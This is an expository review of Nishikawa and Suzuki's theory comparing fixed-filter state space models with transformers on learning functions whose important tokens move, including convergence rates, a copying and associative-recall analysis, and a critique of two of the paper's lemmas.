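# State space models versus transformers on functions of dynamic smoothness: the analysis by Nishikawa and Suzuki

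## State space models, transformers and the rate at which they learn

State space models (SSMs) are neural networks that read a sequence one element at a time while keeping a fixed-size summary of what they have read. They compete with transformers, the networks behind most large language models, which relate every element of a sequence to every other and therefore need more computation on long inputs. In *State Space Models are Comparable to Transformers in Estimating Functions with Dynamic Smoothness*, Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024) asked whether SSMs need more examples than transformers to learn functions where the location of the relevant parts varies from input to input. They proved that, for a certain class of such functions, the bound on the error shrinks at the same polynomial rate for both as the number of examples grows.

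Nishikawa and Suzuki posted the paper in May 2024 and presented it as a poster that July at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference. An expanded version, with added proofs on two synthetic tasks, appeared at ICLR 2025, another major conference in the field, under a new title, *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*. Both researchers work at the University of Tokyo, and Suzuki also directs the deep learning theory team at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute.

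### What attention computes, and its cost

A token is one element of an input sequence, such as a word, an image patch or a DNA base, in the form of a vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around a single operation on tokens, attention. Learned linear maps turn each token into three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the output at position t, the network takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at every position s, and converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values with those weights:

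output(t) = Σₛ w(t,s) v(s), where w(t,s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d)

and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights come from the tokens themselves. If the relevant word moves from position 3 to position 300, its key moves with it, and a large weight can follow it there.

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, and a sequence of length L has L² pairs. For token vectors of length d, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives on the order of L²d operations for the scores, the same again for the weighted sums, and L² numbers to hold in memory. A thousand tokens require a million scores, and a million tokens require a trillion. This is only a problem for long sequences. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention takes less computation than a recurrent layer when the sequence is shorter than the token vectors. Those vectors had 512 entries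 in their model, more than the number of tokens in most machine translation sentences. When generating text, a transformer also has to store the keys and values of all previous tokens.

### The recurrence and its filter

State space models were long familiar in control theory before Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, made them into a practical neural network layer, S4. In the notation of Nishikawa and Suzuki, the layer computes

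x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t)

Here u(t) is one coordinate of the input token at position t, y(t) is the corresponding output, and x(t) is the state, a vector whose size does not depend on the sequence length. A layer runs many copies of this recurrence in parallel. Training determines the parameters A, B, C and D, which stay the same at every position.

Three tokens are enough to see what this amounts to. With an empty state at the start, x(1) = 0:

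- y(1) = Du(1)
- x(2) = Bu(1), so y(2) = CBu(1) + Du(2)
- x(3) = ABu(1) + Bu(2), so y(3) = CABu(1) + CBu(2) + Du(3)

The current token always has weight D, the token before it CB, the one before that CAB, and a token k steps back CAᵏ⁻¹B. Only the distance counts. A weighted sum of this kind is a convolution, and the list of weights D, CB, CAB, … is its filter. (The paper prints the weight at distance k as CAᵏB, one power of A too many for its own recurrence. The slip is harmless: putting CA in place of C and adjusting D gives exactly the printed filter.)

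Different choices of A give very different filters. If the state is a single number, with A = ½ and B = C = 1, the weights on the inputs one, two and three steps back are 1, ½ and ¼, so older inputs have less influence. If A is a rotation matrix, the weights oscillate without fading. Nishikawa and Suzuki build their networks from filters of this second kind, using sums of a sine and a cosine with learned frequencies and amplitudes.

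The convolutional form of the layer suits training, where the whole sequence is available at once. Once the filter is known, the fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes the convolution in about L log L operations for a sequence of length L. For a million tokens, that is about twenty million operations, ignoring constants, whereas attention computes a trillion scores. The recurrent form is better for generation because each new token takes the same amount of work regardless of how much text precedes it, and only the state has to be stored.

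Before S4, computing the filter took the most computation, since repeatedly multiplying by A takes on the order of N²L operations for a state of size N. Gu and colleagues found a form of A that reduces this to roughly N + L, up to logarithmic factors. S4 generated tokens 60 times faster than standard models that work one token at a time. It also reached 88% accuracy on Path-X, a yes-or-no task over 16,384 steps on which all earlier models had done no better than guessing. On language, it performed slightly worse than transformers.

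### Why one fixed filter cannot choose

Suppose a layer has to return the largest of three numbers, as a crude model of selecting the token that matters. Its output at the third position is CABu(1) + CBu(2) + Du(3). To return 1 for each of the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the weights CAB, CB and D must all be 1. The input (1, 1, 1) then gives 3 instead of 1. No choice of matrices avoids this, because the layer is linear in its input and taking the maximum is a nonlinear operation.

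In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used copying to make a related point. A fixed filter can copy tokens if the distance between each token and its copy is constant. If filler of random length separates them, the distance varies between sequences and the filter cannot adjust.

Working SSMs, however, like transformers, alternate between layers that mix tokens and feedforward networks (FNNs), which are nonlinear and act on each token separately. The combination can do things that neither part can do alone. For example, it can compute the larger of two numbers a and b, which equals b + max(a − b, 0). One copy of the filter, with weights 1 and −1, computes a − b, another passes b along, and the FNN that follows takes the positive part of a − b and adds b. Nishikawa and Suzuki remark that most earlier theory of SSMs left out the nonlinear layers. With thousands of tokens, it is much less obvious that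 the FNNs can make up for a rigid filter without becoming absurdly large, and showing this is the hard part of what the paper sets out to prove.

Gu and Dao instead changed the filter. In Mamba, B, C and a step size that controls how quickly the state fades all depend on the current token. The model can therefore leave the state almost unchanged at a filler token and overwrite much of it at an important one. Because the weights no longer depend on distance alone, the model cannot be computed as a convolution using the FFT. Gu and Dao recovered the speed with an algorithm designed around the memory of graphics processors, and the amount of computation still grows only linearly with L.

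Nishikawa and Suzuki's theorems cover only fixed-filter SSMs, such as S4 and Hyena, whose weights on past tokens depend only on distance. They do not cover selective SSMs such as Mamba, which the paper mentions under future work. The 2024 version adds a gate like Hyena's, which multiplies the filter's output, coordinate by coordinate, by a linear function of the current token. This lets the current token rescale the output without changing the filter.

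### Learning a function from noisy examples

Nishikawa and Suzuki compare how well two architectures learn by using nonparametric regression, the statistical problem of estimating an unknown function F without assuming a formula for it. The learner receives n input sequences X₁, …, Xₙ, drawn independently from one distribution, and for each the output Yᵢ = F(Xᵢ) + Gaussian noise. The learner then picks the network with the least squared error on these n examples among all networks of a given architecture and size.

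The estimation error is the expected squared difference between this network and F on inputs from the same distribution. In the paper, a sequence extends back infinitely and has an output at every position, so the error is an average over a finite run of positions. Nishikawa and Suzuki also assume that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, which is reasonable for text or audio.

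The convergence rate is how fast a bound on this error falls as n grows. At a rate of n^(−1/2), four times the data halves the bound. Rates ignore constant factors, so two methods with the same rate may need quite different amounts of data to reach a given accuracy.

For functions of d variables with smoothness s (roughly, s bounded derivatives), the classical rate at which squared error falls with n examples is n^(−2s/(2s+d)) (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017, *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*). A rough derivation divides the unit cube into small cubes of side h and fits a simple polynomial in each. Each of the h^(−d) small cubes contains about nhᵈ examples, so noise contributes a squared error of order 1/(nhᵈ). Within a cube, the true function differs from the polynomial by about hˢ, which contributes h²ˢ. Smaller cubes reduce the second error but increase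 the first. The two balance when h^(2s+d) = 1/n, and the total is then of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

With s = 2 the numbers get out of hand quickly:

| Number of variables d | Exponent 2s/(2s+d) | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 100 | 0.038 | 2²⁶, about 67 million times |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 2²⁵¹, about 4 × 10⁷⁵ times |

This is the curse of dimensionality. Even a short sequence of a thousand tokens has a thousand variables if each token is a single number, and for an infinite sequence the exponent is zero.

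The classical rate is minimax, meaning that no method, including a better network, can beat it on the worst function in the class. Deep networks attain this rate, but *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that they remain subject to the curse of dimensionality unless one assumes more about the function.

The rate can improve if F has structure. If F is a sum of functions of one variable each, the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+1)), a 1985 result by the statistician Charles Stone that *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) cites. For s = 2 the exponent is then 0.8, the same as for a function of one variable, however many variables F has. Schmidt-Hieber assumed instead that F is a chain of functions, each depending on few variables, and showed that deep networks benefit from this structure. Nishikawa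 and Suzuki assume that only a few tokens matter much, though which ones may change with the input.

### Representing, estimating, training

The claim that one architecture can replace another runs together three questions, and evidence on one of them often settles little about the others.

One question is whether the network can represent the function, meaning that some setting of its weights comes close to F. Several earlier results on SSMs address this question. For example, Wang and Xue proved that SSMs with nonlinear layers can approximate any continuous map from sequences to sequences. Such a theorem can hold even if the network must be so large that no realistic amount of data would determine its weights.

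The number of examples a network needs depends on its size. In the calculation with cubes, using more cubes gave a closer fit to F but left fewer examples for each cube. The same trade-off applies to networks, with weights in place of cubes. Nishikawa and Suzuki therefore first prove that a fixed-filter SSM of moderate size can approximate F closely, and then derive the convergence rate by balancing the remaining error against the network's size divided by n.

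The analysis assumes that the learner finds the network with the least squared error on the training data. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step and may stop at a network with a larger error. Schmidt-Hieber keeps a separate term for the difference between the training error a method reaches and the smallest one possible, and shows that a network attains the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, only if this term is small enough. Nishikawa and Suzuki set the term to zero by definition and leave the analysis of training to later work. A fixed-filter SSM and a transformer could therefore have the same theoretical rate but very different errors after gradient descent on the same data.

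## 2021 to 2024: functions whose important tokens move, and two matching rates

The functions in Nishikawa and Suzuki's theorems come from two earlier papers. Okumoto and Suzuki, in *Learnability of convolutional neural networks for infinite dimensional input*, studied functions of infinitely many variables where only a few variables matter much, and these are the same for every input. Takakura and Suzuki (2023), in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, let the positions of the important variables depend on the input and proved a convergence rate for transformers. Nishikawa and Suzuki used almost the same class of functions, and "comparable" in their title means that their rate for SSMs matches the transformer rate up to logarithmic factors.

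### Smoothness as a measure of importance

A function f on the unit cube is a sum of waves, each a product of sines and cosines in the separate variables. Okumoto and Suzuki group these waves by frequency. A label s = (s₁, s₂, …) of whole numbers stands for all waves whose frequency in the variable xⱼ is at least 2^(sⱼ−1) and less than 2^(sⱼ), and sⱼ = 0 means that the wave does not depend on xⱼ at all. The sum of the waves with label s is the frequency component δₛ(f). A function γ then gives each component a weight 2^γ(s), and f is γ-smooth if the weighted sizes have a finite total:

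‖f‖ = ( Σₛ (2^γ(s) ‖δₛ(f)‖)^θ )^(1/θ) < ∞, for some θ ≥ 1.

The theorems assume a total of at most 1, so no component can be larger than 2^(−γ(s)).

Everything depends on γ. Each variable xⱼ has a smoothness parameter aⱼ, and the papers use two ways of combining them:

- mixed smoothness, γ(s) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …
- anisotropic smoothness, γ(s) = the largest of a₁s₁, a₂s₂, …

Suppose two variables have parameters a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 5. For waves that oscillate 8 to 15 times across the unit interval (s = 4), the component of f can be as large as 2⁻⁴, or 1/16, if the waves vary only along x₁. If they vary only along x₂, the limit is 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth. So f can react sharply to small changes in x₁ but hardly at all to small changes in x₂, which is why a variable with a small parameter is important. Mixed smoothness is a stricter condition than anisotropic smoothness. When both parameters equal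 2, waves with s = 4 in both variables can have size 2⁻⁸ in the anisotropic class but only 2⁻¹⁶ in the mixed class.

How hard is such a function to approximate? To get within about 2^(−T) of f, it is enough to keep the components with γ(s) < T. In the anisotropic case this means sⱼ < T/aⱼ for every j. That leaves about 2^(T/aⱼ) frequencies along xⱼ, and multiplying over all variables gives 2^(T/a†) waves, where

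1/a† = 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + 1/a₃ + …

In the mixed case, most of the count comes from waves that use the whole allowance T on the least smooth variable, so a† is the smallest parameter. The theorems require this parameter to be strictly smaller than the next one. In both cases, the number of variables no longer appears, and a† alone measures the difficulty.

Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, had already used this harmonic average for functions of finitely many variables. With infinitely many variables, the sum of reciprocals must converge for a† to be positive. If the parameters in ascending order are 2j² (2, 8, 18, 32 and so on), then 1/a† = π²/12 and a† is about 1.22. If they grew only as 2j, the sum would be infinite and a† would be zero.

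Suzuki summarises the result for convolutional networks in *高次元データ学習における特徴学習の優位性* ("The advantage of feature learning for high-dimensional data"). The networks' error falls at a polynomial rate that depends on a† but not on the input length. One convolutional layer is enough if the parameters grow steadily along the sequence.

### Sorting the tokens before applying the function

In a γ-smooth function, the important positions are the same for every input. Takakura and Suzuki object that inserting one meaningless word into a sentence shifts the position of every word after it. They therefore write the target function as g = f∘Π, where Π rearranges the tokens in order of importance, as scored by a function μ, and f is an ordinary γ-smooth function of the rearranged sequence.

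Nishikawa and Suzuki give a simple example in which every word w has a value r(w) between 0 and 1, and the output is y = f(the largest value in the sequence). Let the words a, b and c have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and let f(x) = x².

| Sequence | Values | After sorting | Output | Output if the middle value changes by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.64 (0.9 becomes 0.8) |
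| b c a | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 (0.4 becomes 0.5) |

The middle position decides the output in one sequence and is irrelevant in the other. A class with fixed smoothness has to treat every position as important, because the largest value could be anywhere. With a parameter of 2 at each of a thousand positions, a† is 0.002, and the learner gets the same tiny exponent, 0.004, that the classical rate gives for a thousand variables. Even a parameter of 2 overstates the smoothness, since the maximum has a kink wherever the two largest values tie. After sorting, only the last position matters, and the problem is as easy as learning a function of one variable.

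"Piecewise" refers to the regions of input space on which the order stays the same. Three tokens have six possible orders, so there are up to six regions. Within each region, g is a γ-smooth function with the same smoothness parameters, but they are assigned to different positions from region to region.

The transformer paper and the SSM paper define importance slightly differently. In Takakura and Suzuki's definition, a token's score can depend on tokens both before and after it, and the tokens sorted are the current one and the V on each side of it. In Nishikawa and Suzuki's definition, the score depends only on the token itself and those before it, and Π sorts the current token and the V before it. This suits a model that reads from left to right, but it is restrictive. In one of their examples, a short passage about a man called Bob is followed by a question about either his job or his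 birthplace, and the question determines which words are important. Their definition fits this example only if the question comes before the passage, because a word's score cannot depend on anything after it.

### What the assumptions buy

Both papers assume that few coordinates are important. They express this as a weak l^α condition, which requires the j-th smallest smoothness parameter to be at least j^α for some α > 0. To reach accuracy 2^(−T), a network then needs only the coordinates whose parameters are at most T, and there are at most T^(1/α) of these. For example, if the parameters are 2j² and T = 20, an accuracy of about one in a million, three coordinates remain. For anisotropic smoothness, the sum that defines a† must also converge, which α > 1 guarantees.

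Takakura and Suzuki tested the idea of sparsity on two photographs of zebras. They divided each into 196 patches, which served as the tokens for a vision transformer that others had trained. At each step they hid the patch whose removal left the model's probability for the correct class highest. The model still classified the zebras correctly with about 90% of the patches hidden, and the patches hidden last were in quite different places in the two pictures. These results fit the assumption but support it only weakly. The procedure used the correct answer to choose what to hide, so it shows that a few patches can be enough, but not that the model normally relies on so few. Two images can't show how quickly importance falls off from one patch to the next, which α describes. Takakura and Suzuki also cite earlier findings that attention weights in trained transformers are often sparse.

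The papers also assume that distant tokens matter less, but only in a mild sense. For the importance function, the smoothness parameter at distance j must grow at least like log j. To accuracy 2^(−T), a score then depends only on tokens within a distance exponential in T. Since the proofs let T grow like log n, where n is the number of examples, this distance can grow as a power of n. For f, the parameters must grow like j^α, where j is the token's rank after sorting rather than its distance, so a token at the far end of the window can still determine the output if its score is high.

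Finally, the i-th highest importance score must exceed the next by at least c/i^β, for constants c and β. If two scores are nearly equal, attention returns a blend of the two tokens. With a guaranteed gap, a network can multiply the scores by a factor large enough for one token to dominate. The condition is demanding. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so the gaps cannot add up to more than 2, which requires β to be above 1 for windows of unlimited length. In the example with word values, a repeated word violates the condition because both copies have the same score. Either copy gives the right answer when the output depends only on the maximum, but in general the theorems do not cover ties.

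### Two theorems with the same exponent

In Takakura and Suzuki's transformer, the first layer estimates the importance of every token, and each later layer uses attention to select one more token, starting with the most important. Attention alone would keep selecting the token with the highest score, so the network records which tokens it has already selected, using nearly perpendicular vectors to label their positions. After about T^(1/α) layers, it has every token it needs, and a feedforward network computes f from them. Nishikawa and Suzuki follow the same plan but replace attention with feedforward networks and a fixed filter.

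Both constructions reach accuracy 2^(−T) with about 2^(T/a†) parameters, ignoring factors that are powers of T and log V. Theorem 4.5 gives this result for SSMs. Either architecture can therefore reach an error of ε with roughly (1/ε)^(1/a†) parameters.

The convergence rate follows from this count by the same kind of balancing as with the small cubes. The squared approximation error is 2^(−2T), and noise contributes roughly the number of parameters divided by n. In place of the number of parameters, the papers strictly use the logarithm of the covering number, the number of networks one needs so that every network in the class is close to one of them. The total is then about

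2^(−2T) + 2^(T/a†)/n.

The two terms are equal when 2^(T(2 + 1/a†)) = n, that is when 2^T = n^(a†/(2a†+1)), and the total is then of order

n^(−2a†/(2a†+1)).

The proof of Theorem 4.6 includes a factor of log n in its choice of T that the published statement omits. As a check, if d variables all have smoothness s, then a† = s/d and the exponent becomes the classical 2s/(2s+d).

For the parameters 2j² and infinitely many tokens, the exponent is 0.71, so 2.7 times as much data halves the main factor of the bound. Length has little effect on the exponent, which would be 0.80 with one token and is already 0.72 with ten. Under mixed smoothness, the same parameters give a† = 2 and an exponent of 0.80 at any length.

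As published, the bounds for piecewise γ-smooth functions are these, where V is the size of the window that Π sorts:

| | Transformers (2023) | Fixed-filter SSMs (Theorem 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Main factor | n^(−2a†/(2a†+1)) | n^(−2a†/(2a†+1)) |
| Power of log n | 5/α + 2 + max(4/α, 4) | at most 21 + 10/α + 20β/α |
| Power of log n if α = β = 1 | 11 | at most 51 |
| Power of log V | 3 | 13 |

V appears only through its logarithm, so the window can grow as any fixed power of n without changing the exponent. Nishikawa and Suzuki conclude from this that SSMs are as efficient as transformers even when the function depends on tokens far back in the sequence.

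### What "comparable" leaves out

The logarithmic factors differ greatly. The power 13 of log V in the SSM bound combines 5 from the depth of the feedforward networks, 5 from the number of nonzero weights in them and 3 from the logarithm of the largest weight. The separation constant β also raises the power of log n for SSMs but not for transformers, because the feedforward networks in SSMs have to approximate the exponential in attention, which must be steeper when scores are closer together. Attention weights add up to one, which keeps a layer's outputs bounded for any number of tokens. SSM filters add tokens up without this constraint, so the window size enters the covering number of SSMs, though only logarithmically.

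Logarithmic factors like these become negligible in the limit but not at any realistic n. The parameters 2j² allow α = 2, and with β = 2 the power of log n is 8.5 for the transformer and 46 for the SSM. If every constant is set to one and log V is ignored, the transformer bound falls below 1 at around 10²⁰ examples and the SSM bound at around 10¹⁶⁸. These numbers are not predictions for actual networks, and they probably reflect loose estimates in the proofs more than differences between the architectures.

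The difference between 51 and 11 also doesn't show that transformers are better. Both theorems give upper bounds, and the true error of either architecture may be much smaller. Ranking them would require a lower bound on the error of at least one. Both theorems also assume that the network fits the training data perfectly and that its size has been chosen to suit a†, which nobody knows in practice.

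The evidence on whether a different method could beat the exponent concerns fixed smoothness. Suzuki and Nitanda's rate for finitely many variables has the same form and is minimax optimal, and Takakura and Suzuki call their rate for fixed anisotropic smoothness near-optimal by comparison with it. Nishimura and Suzuki (2024), in *Minimax Optimality of Convolutional Neural Networks for Infinite Dimensional Input-Output Problems*, proved a lower bound for γ-smooth functions with infinitely many inputs and outputs. Its exponent is (2−r)a†/(2a†+1), where r describes how slowly the outputs shrink along the sequence. This approaches the exponent above as r goes to zero. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, reached the optimal rates for finitely many variables, up to logarithmic factors, with fully connected networks. They did not need the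 cap on nonzero weights that Suzuki and Nitanda relied on and that the transformer and SSM theorems still impose.

None of these papers proves a lower bound for the piecewise class, the functions whose important tokens move. The exponent is probably right for this class too, since having to discover the order of the tokens can hardly make learning easier, but this remains a conjecture.

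## 2025: how a fixed filter selects tokens, and the limit set by memory

To match the transformer's rate, an SSM has to pick out the most important tokens without attention. Lemma 3.3 in the ICLR version of Nishikawa and Suzuki's paper states that a fixed filter, with one FNN before it and another after it, can return the value of the token whose key best matches a query. From this lemma they derive two new theorems, one on copying a string and one on associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs and then returns the value for a queried key. The idea behind the lemma is sound, but the two theorems require more from it than a small state can provide.

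### Attention by adding and dividing

Suppose three tokens have the values 3, 7 and 5 and the importance scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the network should return the value with the highest score. With no query involved, this takes three steps:

1. The first FNN turns each token's score μ into a weight exp(20μ) and outputs two numbers, the weight and the weight times the value. The weights are about 55, 65,660,000 and 22,000.
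2. The filter, with the same weight at every distance, adds up each of these numbers over all tokens.
3. The second FNN divides the sum of weighted values by the sum of weights.

The top token supplies 99.97% of the total weight, and the result is 6.9993. Attention computes the same weighted average. The FNNs compute the nonlinear steps, which are the exponential and the division, so the filter only has to add. The factor 20 must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, because many small weights can add up.

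A query makes this harder. In attention, the weight of an earlier token is exp(κ q·k), where k is its own key, q is the query of the current token and κ sets the sharpness. When the first FNN processes the earlier token, the query has not yet arrived. Nishikawa and Suzuki therefore approximate the weight by a sum of products,

exp(κ q·k) ≈ φ₁(k)ψ₁(q) + φ₂(k)ψ₂(q) + … + φ_N(k)ψ_N(q).

If q and k are single numbers, the power series of the exponential is already a sum of products φₙ(k)ψₙ(q), with terms κⁿkⁿqⁿ/n!. The first FNN computes φₙ(k) and φₙ(k)v for every token, where v is the token's value, and the filter sums each of them over the tokens. At the last position, the second FNN multiplies the n-th sum of φₙ(k)v by ψₙ(q), adds the products over n, and divides by the same expression with φₙ(k) in place of φₙ(k)v.

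The number of channels, or copies of the filter, depends on N because each product needs its own. According to Lemma 3.3, this number need only grow like d³(log²(1/ε) + log²V)/δ² for V tokens, where d is the number of coordinates in a key, δ is the gap between the best match and the next, and ε is the permitted error.

### The claims about copying and recall

In the copying task, a model reads a string and then must reproduce it token by token. By Theorem 3.1, a two-layer fixed-filter SSM can copy random strings of up to V tokens from a vocabulary of K words, failing with probability at most ε. Its size is bounded by a quantity of order log³⁷(1/ε) log⁴²V log⁸K. The network follows a design for a two-layer transformer given by Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues in *Repeat After Me* (2024). It finds an earlier occurrence of the last n tokens and returns the token that came next. This method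 can fail only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the string, which for 300 random letters and n = 5 has a probability below 1%.

In associative recall, a model that reads c 2 a 5 d 1 b 4 and then the query a should answer 5. By Theorem 3.2, a two-layer SSM of size on the order of log¹³K can answer correctly for every possible input. Massaroli and colleagues had needed about √K log²K parameters for Hyena-type models without FNNs.

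We can learn little about any real vocabulary from powers this high. With natural logarithms, log¹³K is larger than K until K reaches about 10²². For 50,000 words it is about 3 × 10¹³, enough to give every word its own slot many times over. The theorem describes what happens as the vocabulary grows without limit, and in that regime the limits of memory become a problem for it.

### What a fixed-size state can hold

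Jelassi and colleagues consider any model that has a finite number of possible states and updates its state with each token. After such a model reads a string, its state determines everything it generates. A model with M possible states can therefore produce at most M different copies, but an alphabet of K tokens gives K^L strings of length L. If all strings are equally likely, the model copies the string correctly with probability at most M/K^L. To succeed half the time, it needs at least L log₂K − 1 bits of memory, or about 1,400 bits for 300 letters.

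This bound holds for any number of layers. Jelassi and colleagues put no restriction on the update rule, so the states of all the layers can count as one large state, and the FNNs between them as part of the rule. More layers therefore help only insofar as they add memory. Nishikawa and Suzuki instead read the bound as a limitation of "a single SSM layer" and write that their two-layer network avoids the need for memory that grows linearly with the string.

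One could defend the theorem by pointing out that it counts parameters, which Jelassi and colleagues carefully distinguish from memory. A network can have few parameters and a large memory. For example, the size of their copying transformer grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, but it stores keys and values for every token. The fixed-filter SSMs in the theorem can't get a large memory this way. Nishikawa and Suzuki show in an appendix that each channel, with its sine and cosine, amounts to a recurrence with four numbers in its state, so an SSM with few channels keeps few numbers in memory. However, the theorems don't limit the precision of these numbers, and a single number with unlimited digits can encode a string of any length.

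A counting argument shows that this workaround also fails for associative recall. Suppose the keys and their order are fixed, only the V values vary, and each of the two layers has h channels. At the last position, which holds the query, the earlier tokens contribute one sum per channel in each layer, or 2h numbers in total. These numbers don't depend on the query, because it comes after those tokens. FNNs do the rest of the computation, and their only nonlinear operation is replacing negative numbers with zero.

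Even with only two possible values, there are 2^V ways to assign them to the keys, and each requires a different list of answers to the V possible queries. Whether the model can handle every assignment depends on how many different lists the 2h numbers can produce.

- For a given query, each unit in an FNN switches on or off at a hyperplane in the space of these 2h numbers, and m hyperplanes cut that space into at most (m+1)^(2h) regions.
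- With V queries and FNNs of width w, each FNN layer adds at most Vw hyperplanes within every existing region. If both FNNs have ℓ layers, this gives at most (Vw+1)^(4hℓ) regions.
- Choosing the highest-scoring of K words adds a factor of at most (VK²+1)^(2h).

Within one region, the answers to all V queries stay the same. A network that always answers correctly must therefore satisfy

V log 2 ≤ 4hℓ log(Vw+1) + 2h log(VK²+1).

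If h, ℓ and w grow only like powers of log K, so does the right-hand side, while the left-hand side grows in proportion to K if the number of pairs V is a fixed share of the vocabulary. For large enough K the inequality fails, and no network of the size given in Theorem 3.2 exists, however precise its numbers. This argument is unpublished, but a reader can reproduce it from the paper's definition of the network. Like the theorem, it concerns growth, and because the powers are high, the inequality fails only for vocabularies far larger than any in use.

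Copying is less clear-cut, because each generated token becomes a new input and might help the network extract information from a very precise stored number. But the network in the proof doesn't rely on such precision. It scores the correct token at least 0.25 above every other token, and weights of the stated size limit how much it can magnify rounding errors, so its stored numbers could be rounded to polylogarithmically many digits without changing any answer. The bound of Jelassi and colleagues then applies, and the network can't copy long strings. A network that copies long strings without such a margin might still exist, but nobody has constructed one.

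### Two lemmas that fail

The error comes from two auxiliary lemmas about N, the number of products. Lemma F.5 is about the peak exp(−κ sin²(π(t−x)/2)), which equals 1 at t = x and falls off on both sides. Nishikawa and Suzuki state that about log²(1/ε) products approximate it to within ε, however sharp the peak. In the proof, they replace exp(−z) with the first terms of its power series. This is accurate for z up to about log(3/ε), but they assume the same accuracy for larger z, where exp(−z) tends to zero and the truncated series grows without limit. For ε = 0.01 the proof uses about 31 terms, and at z = 100 their sum exceeds 10²⁷ in absolute value.

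The lemma itself is false. Take V equally spaced positions and a peak so narrow that it is below 1/(4V) at every position except its own. The values for all pairs of positions form a V × V table with ones on the diagonal and near-zero entries elsewhere. A sum of N products gives a table of rank at most N, but any table within 1/(4V) of this one in every entry has rank V. The sum therefore needs at least V products, so a power of log V is not enough.

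Lemma F.6 extends the approximation to keys with d coordinates by multiplying d sums of N terms each. The product has N^d terms, as in the proof, but the lemma is stated with only N. The difference is large for recall, where the construction uses keys with about 512 log K coordinates for a vocabulary of K words, or about 5,500 when K is 50,000. Even with two terms per coordinate, the product would have 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ terms.

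For keys with a fixed number of coordinates and a fixed gap δ, both problems seem fixable, because the power series can be long enough to cover the necessary range and N^d remains a power of a logarithm. Something like Lemma 3.3 probably holds, with larger exponents. Nishikawa and Suzuki last revised the paper on 5 March 2025, and its public version history shows no later correction.

### Why the regression theorem may survive

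The proof of the regression theorems, which give SSMs the same polynomial rate as transformers, uses Lemma F.5 but not Lemma F.6. It applies Lemma F.5 to build filters that pick out the token at one exact distance, which the network needs to compute importance scores, and again to mask tokens that earlier layers have already selected. The step that records the position of each new selection relies on the same masking. These parts of the written proof are therefore incomplete, but the theorems may still be true, and there may be ways round the gaps.

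Masking by position, for instance, may be unnecessary. Once the network has found the top token in the example with the values 3, 7 and 5, it can subtract that token's share from both sums and divide again. The result is (55 × 3 + 22,000 × 5)/(55 + 22,000), or about 4.995, which is close to the value of the second most important token. The network must first know the top token's value and score very accurately, which is possible with sharper weights, such as exp(60μ). Hyena generates its filter with a small neural network, which can produce a narrow peak from few parameters and so pick out a token at an exact distance. But such a filter no longer has a small recurrent state, which is part of what makes SSMs attractive.

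The counting argument does not rule this out either. In associative recall the query comes last, so any pair may turn out to matter and the state has to preserve them all. In the function class of the regression theorem, a token's score does not depend on later tokens, so it is fixed when the model reads the token, and less important tokens need not remain recoverable from the sum. If the output depends on the three most important tokens out of a million, the state has to preserve only about three tokens.

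Jelassi and colleagues compared the two situations by training models on sequences of at most 30 tokens to find a given short string, the key, and return what followed it. When the key came after the sequence, transformers lost little accuracy on sequences of up to 100 tokens, while Mamba and the LSTM, an older recurrent network, did poorly beyond the training length. When the key came before the sequence, Mamba and the LSTM handled longer sequences perfectly and did better than two of the three transformer variants. A model that sees the key first can ignore everything that does not match it, so it has less to remember. This explanation also applies to fixed-filter SSMs, although the experiment did not include any.

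The example of the passage about Bob, with the question at the end, is a case of the harder situation. Nishikawa and Suzuki suggest an importance function that takes both the passage and the question as input. Takakura and Suzuki's definition allows such a function, but Nishikawa and Suzuki's own definition does not. The two matching rates therefore apply to slightly different classes of functions, and the SSM class leaves out, among others, cases where what was important depends on a later question.

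### What the experiments test

Nishikawa and Suzuki trained one-layer SSMs, two-layer SSMs and transformers on copying and associative recall, varying the size of the SSM's state and the depth of the FNNs. Two-layer SSMs did better than one-layer SSMs, especially with small states and deep FNNs, and performed about as well as transformers. In the recall task, maps of which tokens influenced the answer also looked similar for SSMs and transformers. In a third experiment, on the function of the largest word value described earlier, they compared only one-layer and two-layer SSMs. As the state shrank, the error of the one-layer models rose sharply, and that of the two-layer models rose less.

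These results support the idea that an FNN on each side of the filter helps. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison separated this effect from those of the extra parameters and second state that a second layer also adds. The results do not test the claim about memory, which would require measuring accuracy as the number of pairs or the length of the string grows while the state stays fixed. The written account of the experiments gives no string lengths, vocabulary sizes or numbers of training examples, so it is hard to say how close the models came to the memory limit.

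Training can also produce a gap between the two architectures long before memory runs out. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings. Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers for strings of up to 300 letters, and ten times as many for strings of up to 30. Memory can't explain the larger gap, because a 300-letter string takes up about 1,400 bits and the Mamba models' state held more than 780,000 numbers (24 layers of width 1,024, with 32 state numbers for each coordinate).

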